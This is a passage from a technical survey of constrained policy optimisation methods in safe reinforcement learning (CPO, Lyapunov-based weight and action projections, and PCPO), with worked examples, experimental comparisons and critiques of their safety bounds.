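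The first movement takes the current weights to the nearest point on the linearised boundary, with distance measured by H. The second follows the reward gradient along that boundary, as in Rosen's method, using what remains of the trust region. CPO finds the best combination of the two in a single optimisation, whereas a 2020 successor takes the reward step first and then projects.

A small example shows the possible cases. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.125, so a step has length at most 0.5. Let g = (1, 1) and a = (1, 0), so only the first weight affects the cost.

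| Violation b | Situation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | The full reward step stays within the limit | (0.35, 0.35) |
| −0.2 | The full reward step would cross the limit | (0.20, 0.46) |
| 0.3 | The policy is over the limit, and one step can correct it | (−0.30, 0.40) |
| 0.6 | The policy is over the limit, and one step is not enough | (−0.50, 0) |

When b = −0.2, the policy is still safe, but the constraint already reduces how far the first weight moves. Uchibe and Doya's gradient projection would have applied the constraint only once the policy reached the limit.

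The last row is the recovery step. When no point in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, CPO ignores the reward and uses the whole trust region to lower the cost:

Δθ = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹a.

In the example, this reduces the violation from 0.6 to about 0.1, and the next update can remove the rest. Achiam and colleagues justify the direction as the limit of the ordinary update. As b rises towards 0.5, the trust region and the safe half-space overlap less, and the ordinary update turns towards (−0.5, 0).

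All of these formulas use H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a, which CPO approximates with the conjugate gradient method. The proposed step can therefore violate the surrogate constraints. A backtracking line search checks for this by computing the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the new weights. If the step fails, the algorithm shortens it by a fixed factor and tries again. The check can catch errors from linearisation, but because it reuses the same batch of rollouts, it can't detect that the batch was unrepresentative or that the new policy will visit different states.

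For extra protection, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost. A small network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and the algorithm adds this probability to the cost of each step. The agent then incurs some cost before it reaches the unsafe region, and a rare, all-or-nothing cost becomes smoother.

### The 2017 experiments

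Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip. The circle has a radius of 10 or 15, and the strip extends 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre, so the best safe path leaves out most of the circle. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

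The experiments used a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The point mass and ant were each tested in Circle and Gather, and the humanoid only in Circle, for a total of five environments. Every policy network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. The input and output sizes imply that the networks ranged from about 2,800 weights for the point mass to 9,000 for the humanoid. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather, and each update used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps of experience.

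CPO was compared mainly with a primal-dual method that used the same kind of trust region. Runs with an unconstrained algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), confirmed that the highest-reward behaviour broke the limits. Over 5 runs in each point-mass environment and 10 in each of the others, CPO kept the average cost approximately at the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often overcorrected or undercorrected on the way. CPO controlled the cost better without sacrificing reward.

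These results are for the cost with the safety margin added, except in the point-mass version of Gather. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without the margin and came closer to satisfying it with the margin.

Fixed penalties were hard to tune. In the Circle task, an ant trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 earned high reward but incurred enormous cost, while one trained with a coefficient of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. CPO needs no such coefficient because it recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at every update.

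### Later tests on harder tasks

CPO did worse in a later evaluation that its first author, Achiam, helped run. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards whose positions change in every episode. They trained policies with two hidden layers of 256 units in 18 environments, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per 1,000-step episode. CPO failed to fully satisfy the constraint in nearly all of them, while Lagrangian methods satisfied it more or less reliably. The paper states that this contradicts the 2017 result.

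The figures below are averages over all 18 environments, relative to an unconstrained algorithm that scores 1 on each measure.

| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of the Lagrangian method but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. It also incurred more cost than the Lagrangian method over the whole of training, although its guarantee was supposed to help during that period. On the quadruped, the hardest robot, CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than the unconstrained algorithm's. The Lagrangian method nearly met the limit there, but its return was only 5% of the unconstrained algorithm's, so it had hardly learned the task.

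Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned safety margin. The amount of data may have contributed too. Each update in Safety Gym used about 30 episodes for the simpler robots and 60 for the quadruped. In the 2017 point-mass tasks, where CPO followed the limit most closely, episodes were so short that each update used at least 750 of them. Estimates of b and a are likely to be noisier with fewer episodes and a new layout in each, and CPO uses both to decide how far an update can move.

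Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the Safety Gym results as revealing CPO's limits and turns to improving Lagrangian training instead. The ordinary multiplier depends on the accumulated violation, like the integral term of a PID controller. Adding a proportional term makes it respond immediately to the current violation, which damps oscillations. A derivative term responds to a rising cost before it passes the limit.

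CPO has done better in other tests. Belouadah and colleagues used smaller networks, with two layers of 64 units, and again set the cost limit at 25. CPO's final cost was below the limit in two tasks that restricted speed, at 19.6 for the ant and 18.3 for the humanoid. It was above the limit for a point robot moving to a goal (26.9) and a car pressing buttons (33.3). Whether CPO meets its limit depends heavily on the task and the implementation, and the theoretical bound is too loose to predict the result.

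### What CPO requires of a constraint

CPO requires a cost signal at every time step and a constraint that limits the expected discounted sum of those costs. The constraint doesn't have to be linear in the weights, and CPO doesn't require a formula for the safe set or a model of the robot. A second neural network, the cost value function, learns to predict future cost from each state, and the algorithm uses its predictions to estimate the cost advantages and the gradient a.

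Errors in the estimated constraint gradient can make an update unsafe. If the estimate is too large, the algorithm expects a small correction to reduce the constraint cost by more than it does. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of this gradient for the ant and the humanoid, so they had to use a different setting for the constraint than for the reward.

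The gradient also reflects only dangers the agent has met. If an accident happens in one episode out of 1,000 and every other episode has zero cost, a batch of 30 episodes has a 97% chance of containing no accident. Ray and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of standard algorithms that learn without a model or stored past data, because these algorithms must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

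Even a perfect solution of the constrained problem would not protect individual trajectories, because the limit applies to an average. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adds that total cost doesn't show whether unsafe steps were isolated or consecutive. Ten separate steps just inside a hazard can have nearly the same total cost as ten consecutive steps in it, although the consecutive steps may be far more dangerous for a robot. The paper proposes also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. CPO could limit the length of this run only if it were expressed as a cost for each step.

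## Lyapunov constraints on weights or on actions, 2018 and 2019

CPO's guarantee is loose because a new policy may visit different states from the old one. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by limiting what the new policy does in each state. The limit on total cost then holds whichever states the policy visits. In 2019 they extended the method to robots with continuous actions, correcting either the policy's weights or its actions.

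### One limit becomes a condition in every state

Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable. The standard example is energy: if friction keeps draining a pendulum's energy, the pendulum must come to rest, and nobody has to calculate its path. Chow and colleagues track a safety budget instead of energy. Their Lyapunov function L gives each state s a non-negative number L(s), and a policy must satisfy

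C(s) + γE[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

in every state, where s′ is the next state. The budget in s has to cover the cost of the current step and the discounted budget for whatever comes next. (The 2018 paper adds up costs without discounting until the episode ends. The discounted form is from 2019.)

Applying the condition again and again from the starting state s₀ gives

L(s₀) ≥ C(s₀) + γE[L(s₁)] ≥ C(s₀) + γE[C(s₁)] + γ²E[L(s₂)] ≥ …

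Since L is never negative, L(s₀) is at least J_C, the discounted sum of costs. So if L(s₀) is at most h, the policy is within its limit. Each step of the argument involves only one state and what the policy does there.

These conditions are still weaker than state-wise constraints, because together they guarantee only that J_C ≤ h.

### The 2018 construction

The usual difficulty with Lyapunov methods is finding L. Chow and colleagues build it from a baseline policy that already meets the limit h. The baseline's expected future cost, V_C(s), is a valid Lyapunov function, but using it would require the new policy to be at least as safe as the baseline in every state. If the baseline's cost return J_C is below h, they distribute the slack, h − J_C, among the states as an auxiliary cost e(s). L(s) is then the expected discounted sum of C + e under the baseline.

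One way to share it is a linear program that maximises the sum of e(s) over all states without overspending. An allowance in a rarely visited state uses up little of the budget, so the solution gives everything to the least visited state and nothing to the others. The simpler alternative, which Chow and colleagues use with neural networks, gives every state the same allowance:

e = (1 − γ)(h − J_C).

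The Lyapunov condition then requires the new policy's average cost advantage over the baseline to be at most e in every state. By the identity behind CPO, the cost return can then rise by at most e/(1 − γ), which is exactly the remaining budget. This bound holds whichever states the new policy visits, so it doesn't require a trust region.

To update the policy, the algorithm solves a small linear program in each state, choosing the action probabilities that maximise expected return subject to the Lyapunov condition for that state. Suppose γ = 0.99, h = 10 and the baseline has a cost return of 6, so e = 0.04. In the starting state, the baseline always takes an action with a predicted future cost of 6. Another action earns more reward but has a predicted future cost of 8. Moving one percentage point of probability to it adds 0.02 to the expected cost, so the new policy can take it at most 2%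 of the time.

This condition is conservative. If the agent never returns to the starting state, it could take the second action every time and still have a cost return of 8. The condition rules out that policy because it must hold even for a policy that meets such a choice at every step. Repeating the update helps because each new policy becomes the next baseline. In this example, after 69 updates, the agent can take the second action every time.

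Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, every later one is safe too and performs at least as well. They also prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one when the baseline is close enough to it, but this condition is very strict. In one of their test problems, episodes last up to 200 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step and the limit is 5. Even a baseline with no cost would have to be within a total variation distance of about 0.00006 of the optimal policy in every state.

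That problem is a grid of 25 by 25 squares, which the agent must cross in as few moves as possible while limiting its contact with obstacles. Given the rules of the grid, the algorithm stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. Lagrangian methods began to exceed the limit as the obstacles became denser. An older approach, which divides the limit equally among the time steps, was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. On a 60 by 60 grid, solving the linear programs for all the states took about 25 seconds per update, or about 25 minutes for the 60 updates the algorithm needed. Solving the whole problem exactly as a single linear program took over 9,500 seconds, or more than two and a half hours.

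When there are too many states to visit one by one, the algorithm solves the linear program for a sample of them and trains a neural network to imitate the solutions. Chow and colleagues tested this on the grid too, starting from a random policy. Once training found a safe policy, later policies remained safe.

### Projecting the weights

A linear program over action probabilities needs a finite list of actions, but a motor command can take any value in a range. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) replaced the linear program with two kinds of projection. Both use a cost critic, Q_C(s, u), a neural network that predicts the future cost of taking action u in state s.

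The first, θ-projection, works on the weights. In each state, the average of Q_C under the new policy may exceed its average under the current policy by at most e. Linearising this at the current weights gives

a(s)ᵀΔθ ≤ e,

where a(s) is the gradient, with respect to θ, of the policy's average predicted cost in state s. Each state therefore contributes one half-space of weights, and a safe update has to lie in all of them. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, there are infinitely many.

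An algorithm could enforce only the constraint that is closest to failing, but the identity of that state can change abruptly during an update. The maximum is therefore not differentiable, which can make training unstable. Chow and colleagues average the constraints over M sampled states instead:

āᵀΔθ ≤ e, where ā = (a(s₁) + … + a(s_M))/M.

This leaves a single half-space but loses the guarantee for each state. Suppose e = 0.04 as before, and an update raises the predicted cost by 0.10 in one sampled state and lowers it by 0.06 in another. The average change is 0.02, so the update satisfies the constraint. If the new policy is in states like the first 80% of the time, its average cost advantage is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.068. Its cost return rises by 6.8, although the remaining budget was 4.

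The averaged constraint turns out to be the one in CPO. Substituting the formula for e and dividing by 1 − γ gives

J_C + āᵀΔθ/(1 − γ) ≤ h.

Here ā/(1 − γ) is CPO's constraint gradient a, and J_C − h is the violation b, so the constraint becomes b + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0. Chow and colleagues therefore describe CPO without its line search as a special case of θ-projection. Once the algorithm averages the constraints, the Lyapunov argument therefore gives no more protection than CPO does.

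In place of CPO's fixed trust region, θ-projection uses a penalty on KL divergence with weight β. The update solves

maximise gᵀΔθ − ½β ΔθᵀHΔθ subject to b + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0,

and the solution is

Δθ = H⁻¹(g − νa)/β, where ν = max(0, (aᵀH⁻¹g + βb)/(aᵀH⁻¹a)).

This is the natural gradient step H⁻¹g/β followed by a projection onto the half-space, with distance measured by H. It requires the same products with H⁻¹ as CPO.

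Chow and colleagues combined θ-projection with two standard training algorithms to make SPPO and SDDPG. SPPO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh rollouts, and SDDPG builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can also reuse stored experience. In their pseudocode, SDDPG computes ν with the formula above but then follows an ordinary gradient without H⁻¹, so its update isn't an exact projection.

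### Projecting the action

The second method, a-projection, adapts the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018), which corrects each action before the robot carries it out. Let v be the action that the policy proposes in state s, and u_B the action that the baseline would take there. The method looks for the action u closest to v such that

Q_C(s, u) − Q_C(s, u_B) ≤ e.

Let z be the gradient of Q_C with respect to the action, measured at u_B. Linearising the constraint gives zᵀ(u − u_B) ≤ e, which is a half-space of actions, and the usual projection formula applies:

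u = v − z · max(0, zᵀ(v − u_B) − e) / ‖z‖².

For example, suppose an action consists of a forward speed and a turning speed, with u_B = (0.2, 0), v = (0.6, 0.3), z = (0.5, 0) and e = 0.04. The proposed action v raises the predicted cost by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is 0.16 more than e allows. Dividing 0.16 by ‖z‖² = 0.25 gives 0.64, so the corrected action is (0.6, 0.3) − 0.64 × (0.5, 0) = (0.28, 0.3). The correction reduces the robot's forward speed and leaves its turning speed unchanged.

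The 2019 paper prints this formula with a plus sign before the correction, which would push the action further into the unsafe region. The group's 2020 robotics conference version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, has the correct minus sign. It also adds an option to pull the action towards u_B, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

The formula works when no more than one constraint is active at a time. Otherwise, the layer has to solve a small quadratic program. Either way, the projection has only as many variables as the action has dimensions, from two to eight in the experiments, and needs no Fisher matrix. Projecting the action also restores a separate condition for each state, because the layer checks the condition at the robot's current state. The layer is differentiable, so the network can train with the correction in place.

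The disadvantage is that the weights alone no longer define the safe policy. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), which proposes a related method without projection, notes that each safe policy contains a projection layer that relies on earlier safe policies. To calculate u_B, the robot needs the previous policy, whose own projection layer needs the policy before it. Training a new network to imitate the corrected policy removes this dependence, but the new network only approximates that policy.

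### Simulated robots and a real one

Chow and colleagues compared the two projections on four simulated tasks, with 10 random seeds for each algorithm. The sizes they give imply that the network for the average action had between 6,000 and 9,000 weights.

| Task | What incurs a cost of 1 | Maximum steps | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe (two-legged runner) | Each step with speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
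| Point-Circle | Each step outside a strip | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Each bomb collected | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | Each bomb collected | 500 | 10 | 5 |

In many cases, action projection converged faster than weight projection and violated the constraint less. Chow and colleagues suggest that its updates are less conservative and its gradients smoother. Action projection also restores the per-state condition, which may have helped. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO, but PPO controlled the cost better. Lagrangian training tended to fluctuate around the limit. With DDPG on Point-Circle, it earned much more reward than the projection methods but also violated the constraint more.

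Several details weaken the comparison. The limits in the Gather tasks were lenient, at 2 to 10 bombs, whereas Achiam and colleagues had allowed an average of 0.1 or 0.2. Ant-Gather starts with only eight bombs, so a limit of 10 would restrict nothing if each bomb counts once. The experiments also used SPPO as a substitute for CPO, so they don't show how either projection compares with CPO's line search. The pseudocode for θ-projection also ends with an action projection. If the experiments included that step, they compared action projection alone with both projections combined.

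In the other test, a wheeled robot had to navigate to a goal 5 to 10 metres away, using a laser scanner and no map. The cost depended on its speed during collisions, so it could brush against a wall but not ram one. In simulation, the projection methods reached the goal within the collision allowance more often than Lagrangian or unconstrained training. They kept this advantage in a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away, though every method became less successful as the distance grew.

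However, every algorithm finished training with an average cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned networks, randomness in the task and a limit that may have been too strict. A strict limit only partly explains the result, since a method that starts from a safe policy and keeps every update safe should never end above the limit. The starting policy, at least one update, or both must have been unsafe.

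They then installed the policy trained with DDPG and action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kg and can travel at 7 km/h. It drove 500 metres through an office, repeating 12 tasks five times each, and avoided furniture and people. It wobbled, which it hadn't done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped, and it sometimes stopped when it could find no clear path. The drive is encouraging evidence about the finished policy, but it did not test safety during training, because the robot had learned in simulation.

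### The baseline and the cost critic

Both projections need to start from a safe policy, as *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) also notes. If the baseline exceeds its limit, h − J_C is negative and so is e. The new policy then has to be safer than the baseline in every state, including states where no available action reduces the future cost. In this situation, Chow and colleagues suggest ignoring the reward and following the gradient that lowers the cost, much like CPO's recovery step. They also suggest training with a limit slightly below the real one. In principle, the first baseline could be the policy with the lowest possible cost, but an agent without a model would have to learn that policy too, and could have accidents while learning it.

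The cost critic must detect very small differences. In HalfCheetah-Safe, the cost limit is 50 over 200 steps. Without discounting, a baseline policy with no cost has an allowance of 50/200 = 0.25 per step, and one with a cost of 45 has only 0.025, while the critic predicts totals of up to 200. As the policy's cost approaches the limit, the allowance shrinks towards zero, and even a small critic error can make an unsafe change look acceptable. Weight projection averages the critic's errors over many states, so some may cancel out, whereas action projection relies on the critic's slope in a single state. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* reports tests in which SDDPG was more sensitive to critic errors than the method without projection. Chow and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 version that their algorithms have no provable safety guarantee, because the theory does not account for these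 errors.

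## Separating the reward step from the projection step, 2020

When no update satisfies both the trust region and the cost limit, CPO uses a recovery step that ignores the reward. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two instead. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes a trust region step that ignores the cost limit, then projects the result onto the half-space defined by the linearised cost constraint. The projection always has a solution, because the half-space has a nearest point however far away the policy is.

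### The two-step update

The reward step solves

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

The best point lies on the edge of the trust region and has the form Δθ = ηH⁻¹g. Substituting this into the edge condition gives ½η²q = δ, where q = gᵀH⁻¹g as in CPO, so η = √(2δ/q). The resulting step is the update of TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm.

The second step moves to the closest point that satisfies b + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0. Yang and colleagues offer two distances, and one matrix L covers both: L = I gives Euclidean distance between weights, and L = H approximates the KL divergence between policies. After the reward step, the left side of the constraint equals ηr + b, where r = gᵀH⁻¹a. If that is positive, the half-space formula removes exactly that amount:

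Δθ = ηH⁻¹g − L⁻¹a · max(0, ηr + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a).

PCPO estimates g, a and b from rollouts, as CPO does. The Euclidean version computes one product with H⁻¹, for the reward step, and the KL version computes a second, H⁻¹a, for the projection.

The KL version of PCPO is almost the same as θ-projection, which Chow and colleagues published a year earlier. Setting η = 1/β turns one formula into the other. But PCPO calculates η from the size of the trust region, whereas in θ-projection the user has to choose the penalty weight β. Yang and colleagues also criticise θ-projection for lacking provable guarantees.

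The PCPO paper presents the method as needing no line search, but not every implementation omits it. OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. According to its documentation page *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, the PCPO update goes through the library's CPO search routine before it changes the network.

### One update worked by hand

A policy with two weights shows how the methods differ. Let H be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so a change in the first weight alters the policy more than an equal change in the second. Let g = (2, 1), a = (1, 1) and δ = 1, with both weights currently zero. The policy is under its limit, with b = −0.5.

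Here H⁻¹g = (0.5, 1) and q = 2, so η = 1 and the reward step reaches (0.5, 1). The predicted cost there exceeds the limit by 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1. Euclidean projection subtracts 0.5 from each weight. KL projection subtracts 0.8 × (0.25, 1) = (0.2, 0.8), which leaves more of the change in the first weight. CPO skips the intermediate point and picks the best point that satisfies both conditions. The table gives these results and those for a policy well over its limit, with b = 2.

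| Violation b | Method | New weights | Predicted change in reward | KL divergence (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | PCPO, Euclidean | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | PCPO, KL | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | CPO | (0.7, −0.2) | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | PCPO, Euclidean | (−1.25, −0.75) | −3.25 | 3.41 |
| 2 | PCPO, KL | (−0.2, −1.8) | −2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | CPO, recovery step | (−0.32, −1.26) | −1.9 | 1 |

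When b = −0.5, all three methods finish on the boundary of the linearised constraint. The updates from CPO and the KL version of PCPO are each the sum of a move to the nearest point on the boundary, (0.1, 0.4), and a multiple of (0.2, −0.2), which runs along the boundary. The multiple is 3 for CPO and 1 for PCPO. PCPO's reward step uses the whole trust region, but the projection then partly cancels that step, so the final update has only a fifth of the allowed divergence.

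By construction, CPO's update has the highest predicted reward of any update that meets the same two conditions. If PCPO earns more reward in practice, the cause must be something other than a higher predicted reward, such as estimation errors or what happens after a violation.

When b = 2, the nearest point on the boundary has a KL divergence of 1.6, so it lies outside the trust region and CPO has no feasible point. Its recovery step stops at the edge with a predicted violation of about 0.42 still to remove. Both versions of PCPO reach the boundary, but they leave the trust region to do so, and the linear approximation that defines the boundary is less reliable out there. With KL projection, the divergence after an active projection is

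δ + (b² − η²r²) / (2s), where s = aᵀH⁻¹a,

so the update leaves the trust region whenever the violation b is larger than the change in cost, ηr, that the reward step would cause. PCPO gives up the trust region to satisfy the constraint, and CPO does the reverse.

### Bounds on the violation

Yang and colleagues prove two bounds for the KL version. If the current policy is safe, the bound on constraint violation is the same as CPO's, and a matching bound limits how far the reward can fall. Projection onto a convex set never increases distances and does not move a safe policy, so the new policy stays within δ of the old one. The rest of the proof follows Achiam and colleagues.

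If the current policy is unsafe, that argument fails, and the bound becomes

J_C(new) ≤ h + √(2(δ + b²/(2s)))·γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is again the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Setting b = 0 gives CPO's bound. The extra term, b²/(2s), is the divergence needed to cross back over the boundary. In the example with b = 2, the bound allows a total divergence of 2.6, while the actual value is 1.7.

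Both bounds are as loose as CPO's. Yang and colleagues used δ = 0.0001 and, for the robot tasks, γ = 0.995. With these values, the first bound allows an overshoot of about 560ε, while the highest possible cost return is 200 if each step's cost is 0 or 1.

The second theorem also bounds the loss of reward for an unsafe policy, but its proof has a gap. It reuses the first theorem's proof, which drops the new policy's average reward advantage. This is valid when the advantage is positive or zero, but returning to safety often lowers reward, as in the lower half of the table. If γ were 0, the stated bound would rule out any loss of reward.

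The projection step as printed also contains a smaller error. It adds the average cost advantage to J_C without dividing by 1 − γ, although the proof does divide. Taken literally, the printed step would underestimate an update's effect on the cost by a factor of 200 when γ = 0.995.

Neither bound covers Euclidean projection, which can leave the trust region even when the starting policy is safe. With H, a and δ from the example, but g = (0, 1) and b = 0, the reward step goes to (0, 1.41). Euclidean projection then moves it to (−0.71, 0.71), where the divergence is 1.25, which exceeds δ.

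### Where the updates come to rest

The convergence theorem shows that PCPO with KL projection stops either inside the constraint set or at a boundary point where g = αa for some α ≥ 0. Rosen's method has the same stopping condition.

With Euclidean projection, the condition on the boundary is H⁻¹g = αa, which usually holds at a different point. In the example, the Euclidean version stops where g is proportional to (4, 1), even though moving along the boundary in the direction (1, −1) would still raise the reward. Thomas and colleagues had warned of this in 2013, when they showed that a natural gradient step needs a projection that uses the same matrix H.

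The theorem adds conditions under which each update improves the reward. The KL version does so if the smallest singular value of H is above Mη/2, where M bounds the curvature of the reward. The singular values of H measure how strongly the policy responds to weight changes in different directions. A network can easily fail to meet the KL condition. In the policy u = θ₂θ₁s, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the policy unchanged, so H has a singular value of zero. PCPO's formula also uses the inverse of H, which doesn't exist in this case.

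The worked example contradicts the Euclidean part of the theorem, which requires η < 2/M and no singular value of H above 1. When the policy is exactly on its limit (b = 0), Euclidean projection gives (−0.25, 0.25), and the reward falls by 0.25. KL projection moves the opposite way along the boundary, to (0.2, −0.2), and the reward rises by 0.2. The example meets the first condition because its reward is linear, so M can be as small as one likes. Dividing both H and δ by 4 meets the second without changing either update. The proof wrongly treats multiplication by H⁻¹ as stretching every direction equally.

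A good stopping condition still doesn't guarantee a good policy. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the reward 5x² − y², which has no upper limit under the constraint x + y ≤ −1. Starting from (0.5, −2), the KL version stops, while the Euclidean version keeps increasing the reward indefinitely. The only boundary point where g is a multiple of a is (0.25, −1.25), which has the lowest reward on the boundary.

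### Testing the convexity assumption

These results all assume a closed, convex constraint set. Without convexity, projection can move the new policy further from the old one than the reward step did, and the proofs of the bounds fail.

The convexity assumption holds for the half-space used in each update. It also holds for the surrogate constraint before linearisation if the policy can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state, because the surrogate is linear in those probabilities. A neural network can represent only some of these policies. If it outputs normal distributions, for example, the average of two of its policies usually has two peaks, which the network can't represent.

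The true safe set can be non-convex even for very simple policies. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves in a lemma that some CMDPs have a non-convex set of safe weights. For example, suppose a risky action in the first state leads to a second state, where another risky action causes an accident with a cost of 1. Any other choice ends the run. If the agent takes the two risks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its expected cost is p₁p₂. With a limit of 0.25, the policies (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) are safe because each has a cost of 0.2, but the policy halfway between them, (0.6, 0.6), is unsafe because it has a cost of 0.36. The weights here are the action probabilities themselves, so the non-convexity doesn't come from a neural network.

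The set becomes convex if we describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected cost is linear in these frequencies. Averaging the occupancy measures of the two safe policies gives an agent that takes the first risk 60% of the time and, once in the second state, takes the second risk a third of the time. This agent's expected cost is 0.2, so it is safe.

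*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a table of frequencies for every combination of time step, state, action and next state, then applies a KL projection onto the safe set. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, the table would need infinitely many entries.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real constraint set may not be convex, but argue that the linear approximation is accurate when δ is small. This argument is reasonable for a safe policy under KL projection. For an unsafe policy, however, δ limits only the reward step, and the projection step can be as large as needed to correct the violation.

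Ding and colleagues prove convergence without assuming convexity. They combine natural gradient steps with a Lagrange multiplier and show that, for policies stored as a table, the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation over T updates both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. But safe updates can offset unsafe ones in that average, so the result gives little information about any single policy during training.

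### Experiments on robots and traffic

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four types of task. Circle and Gather come from the CPO paper and use a point mass and a four-legged ant as the robots. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep a light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers a group of autonomous vehicles where traffic merges, and must not hold human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds.

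| Task | Hidden layers | Time steps per update | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 64 and 32 units | 50,000 | 5 |
| Point Gather | 64 and 32 units | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Ant Circle | 64 and 32 units | 100,000 | 10 |
| Ant Gather | 64 and 32 units | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Grid | 16 and 16 units | 10,000 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 50 and 25 units | 25,000 | 0 |

The sizes imply networks of roughly 3,000 to 9,000 weights. Each algorithm ran five times on each task, without the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost.

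On average, PCPO had more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the best existing methods. The gap was widest on the simplest robot, where PCPO accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO at equal reward in Point Circle and 15 times less in Point Gather. In Bottleneck, it accumulated 5.42 times less. With Lagrangian training, the constraint value fluctuated around its limit in Point Circle, and a fixed penalty worked only after a laborious search for the right coefficient.

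Yang and colleagues write that only PCPO learned policies that met the constraint in every task. This can't be true of both versions of PCPO, because the KL version violated the constraint in Grid more than unconstrained TRPO did. They attribute this to inaccurate conjugate gradient solutions. They also report slightly more violation in the traffic tasks than in the easier ones, which they attribute to the complexity of the behaviour and the non-convex constraint set.

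The small trust region may have given PCPO an advantage. Every algorithm used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. CPO's recovery step can lower the predicted cost by at most √(2δs), so the smaller δ makes this maximum ten times smaller. PCPO's projection removes the whole predicted violation whatever δ is. These longer steps probably explain some of PCPO's speed in reaching the limit, and a test with several values of δ would have shown how much.

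Yang and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, they cut the data to 1% of its former size, or 500 time steps per update in the point-mass tasks. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both. In the second, they set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area. CPO needed more recovery steps, and only the KL version of PCPO met the constraint with the highest reward.

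Neither distance was better throughout:

- **Euclidean projection** satisfied the constraint better overall, and accumulated less violation in all the tasks except Point Circle and Point Gather. It doesn't use H in the projection, so a poor estimate of H can't spoil the direction of the correction.
- **KL projection** improved the reward more steadily in all the tasks. The Euclidean version's reward fluctuated in Point Circle and both ant tasks.

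The version with the higher final reward depended on the task. The Euclidean version was ahead in Ant Circle after about 2,250 updates but behind in Point Gather. Yang and colleagues suggest using the singular values of H to choose between the two versions, but leave an automatic rule to future work.

### Several constraints at once

A robot may have to avoid collisions, save energy and stay upright, which gives three half-spaces. Yang and colleagues suggest extending PCPO with alternating projections, which project the point onto each half-space in turn and repeat the cycle until it lies in all three.

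Projecting onto each linearised constraint in turn finds a point that satisfies them all, but it may not be the nearest one. Take the constraints x + y ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, and start from (1, 3). Projecting onto the first gives (−1, 1), and then projecting onto the second gives (−1, 0), which satisfies both. The opposite order gives (1, 0) and then (0.5, −0.5), which also satisfies both. The nearest point that satisfies both is (0, 0). In PCPO, the order of the constraints can therefore change the new policy, and the correction can be larger than necessary.

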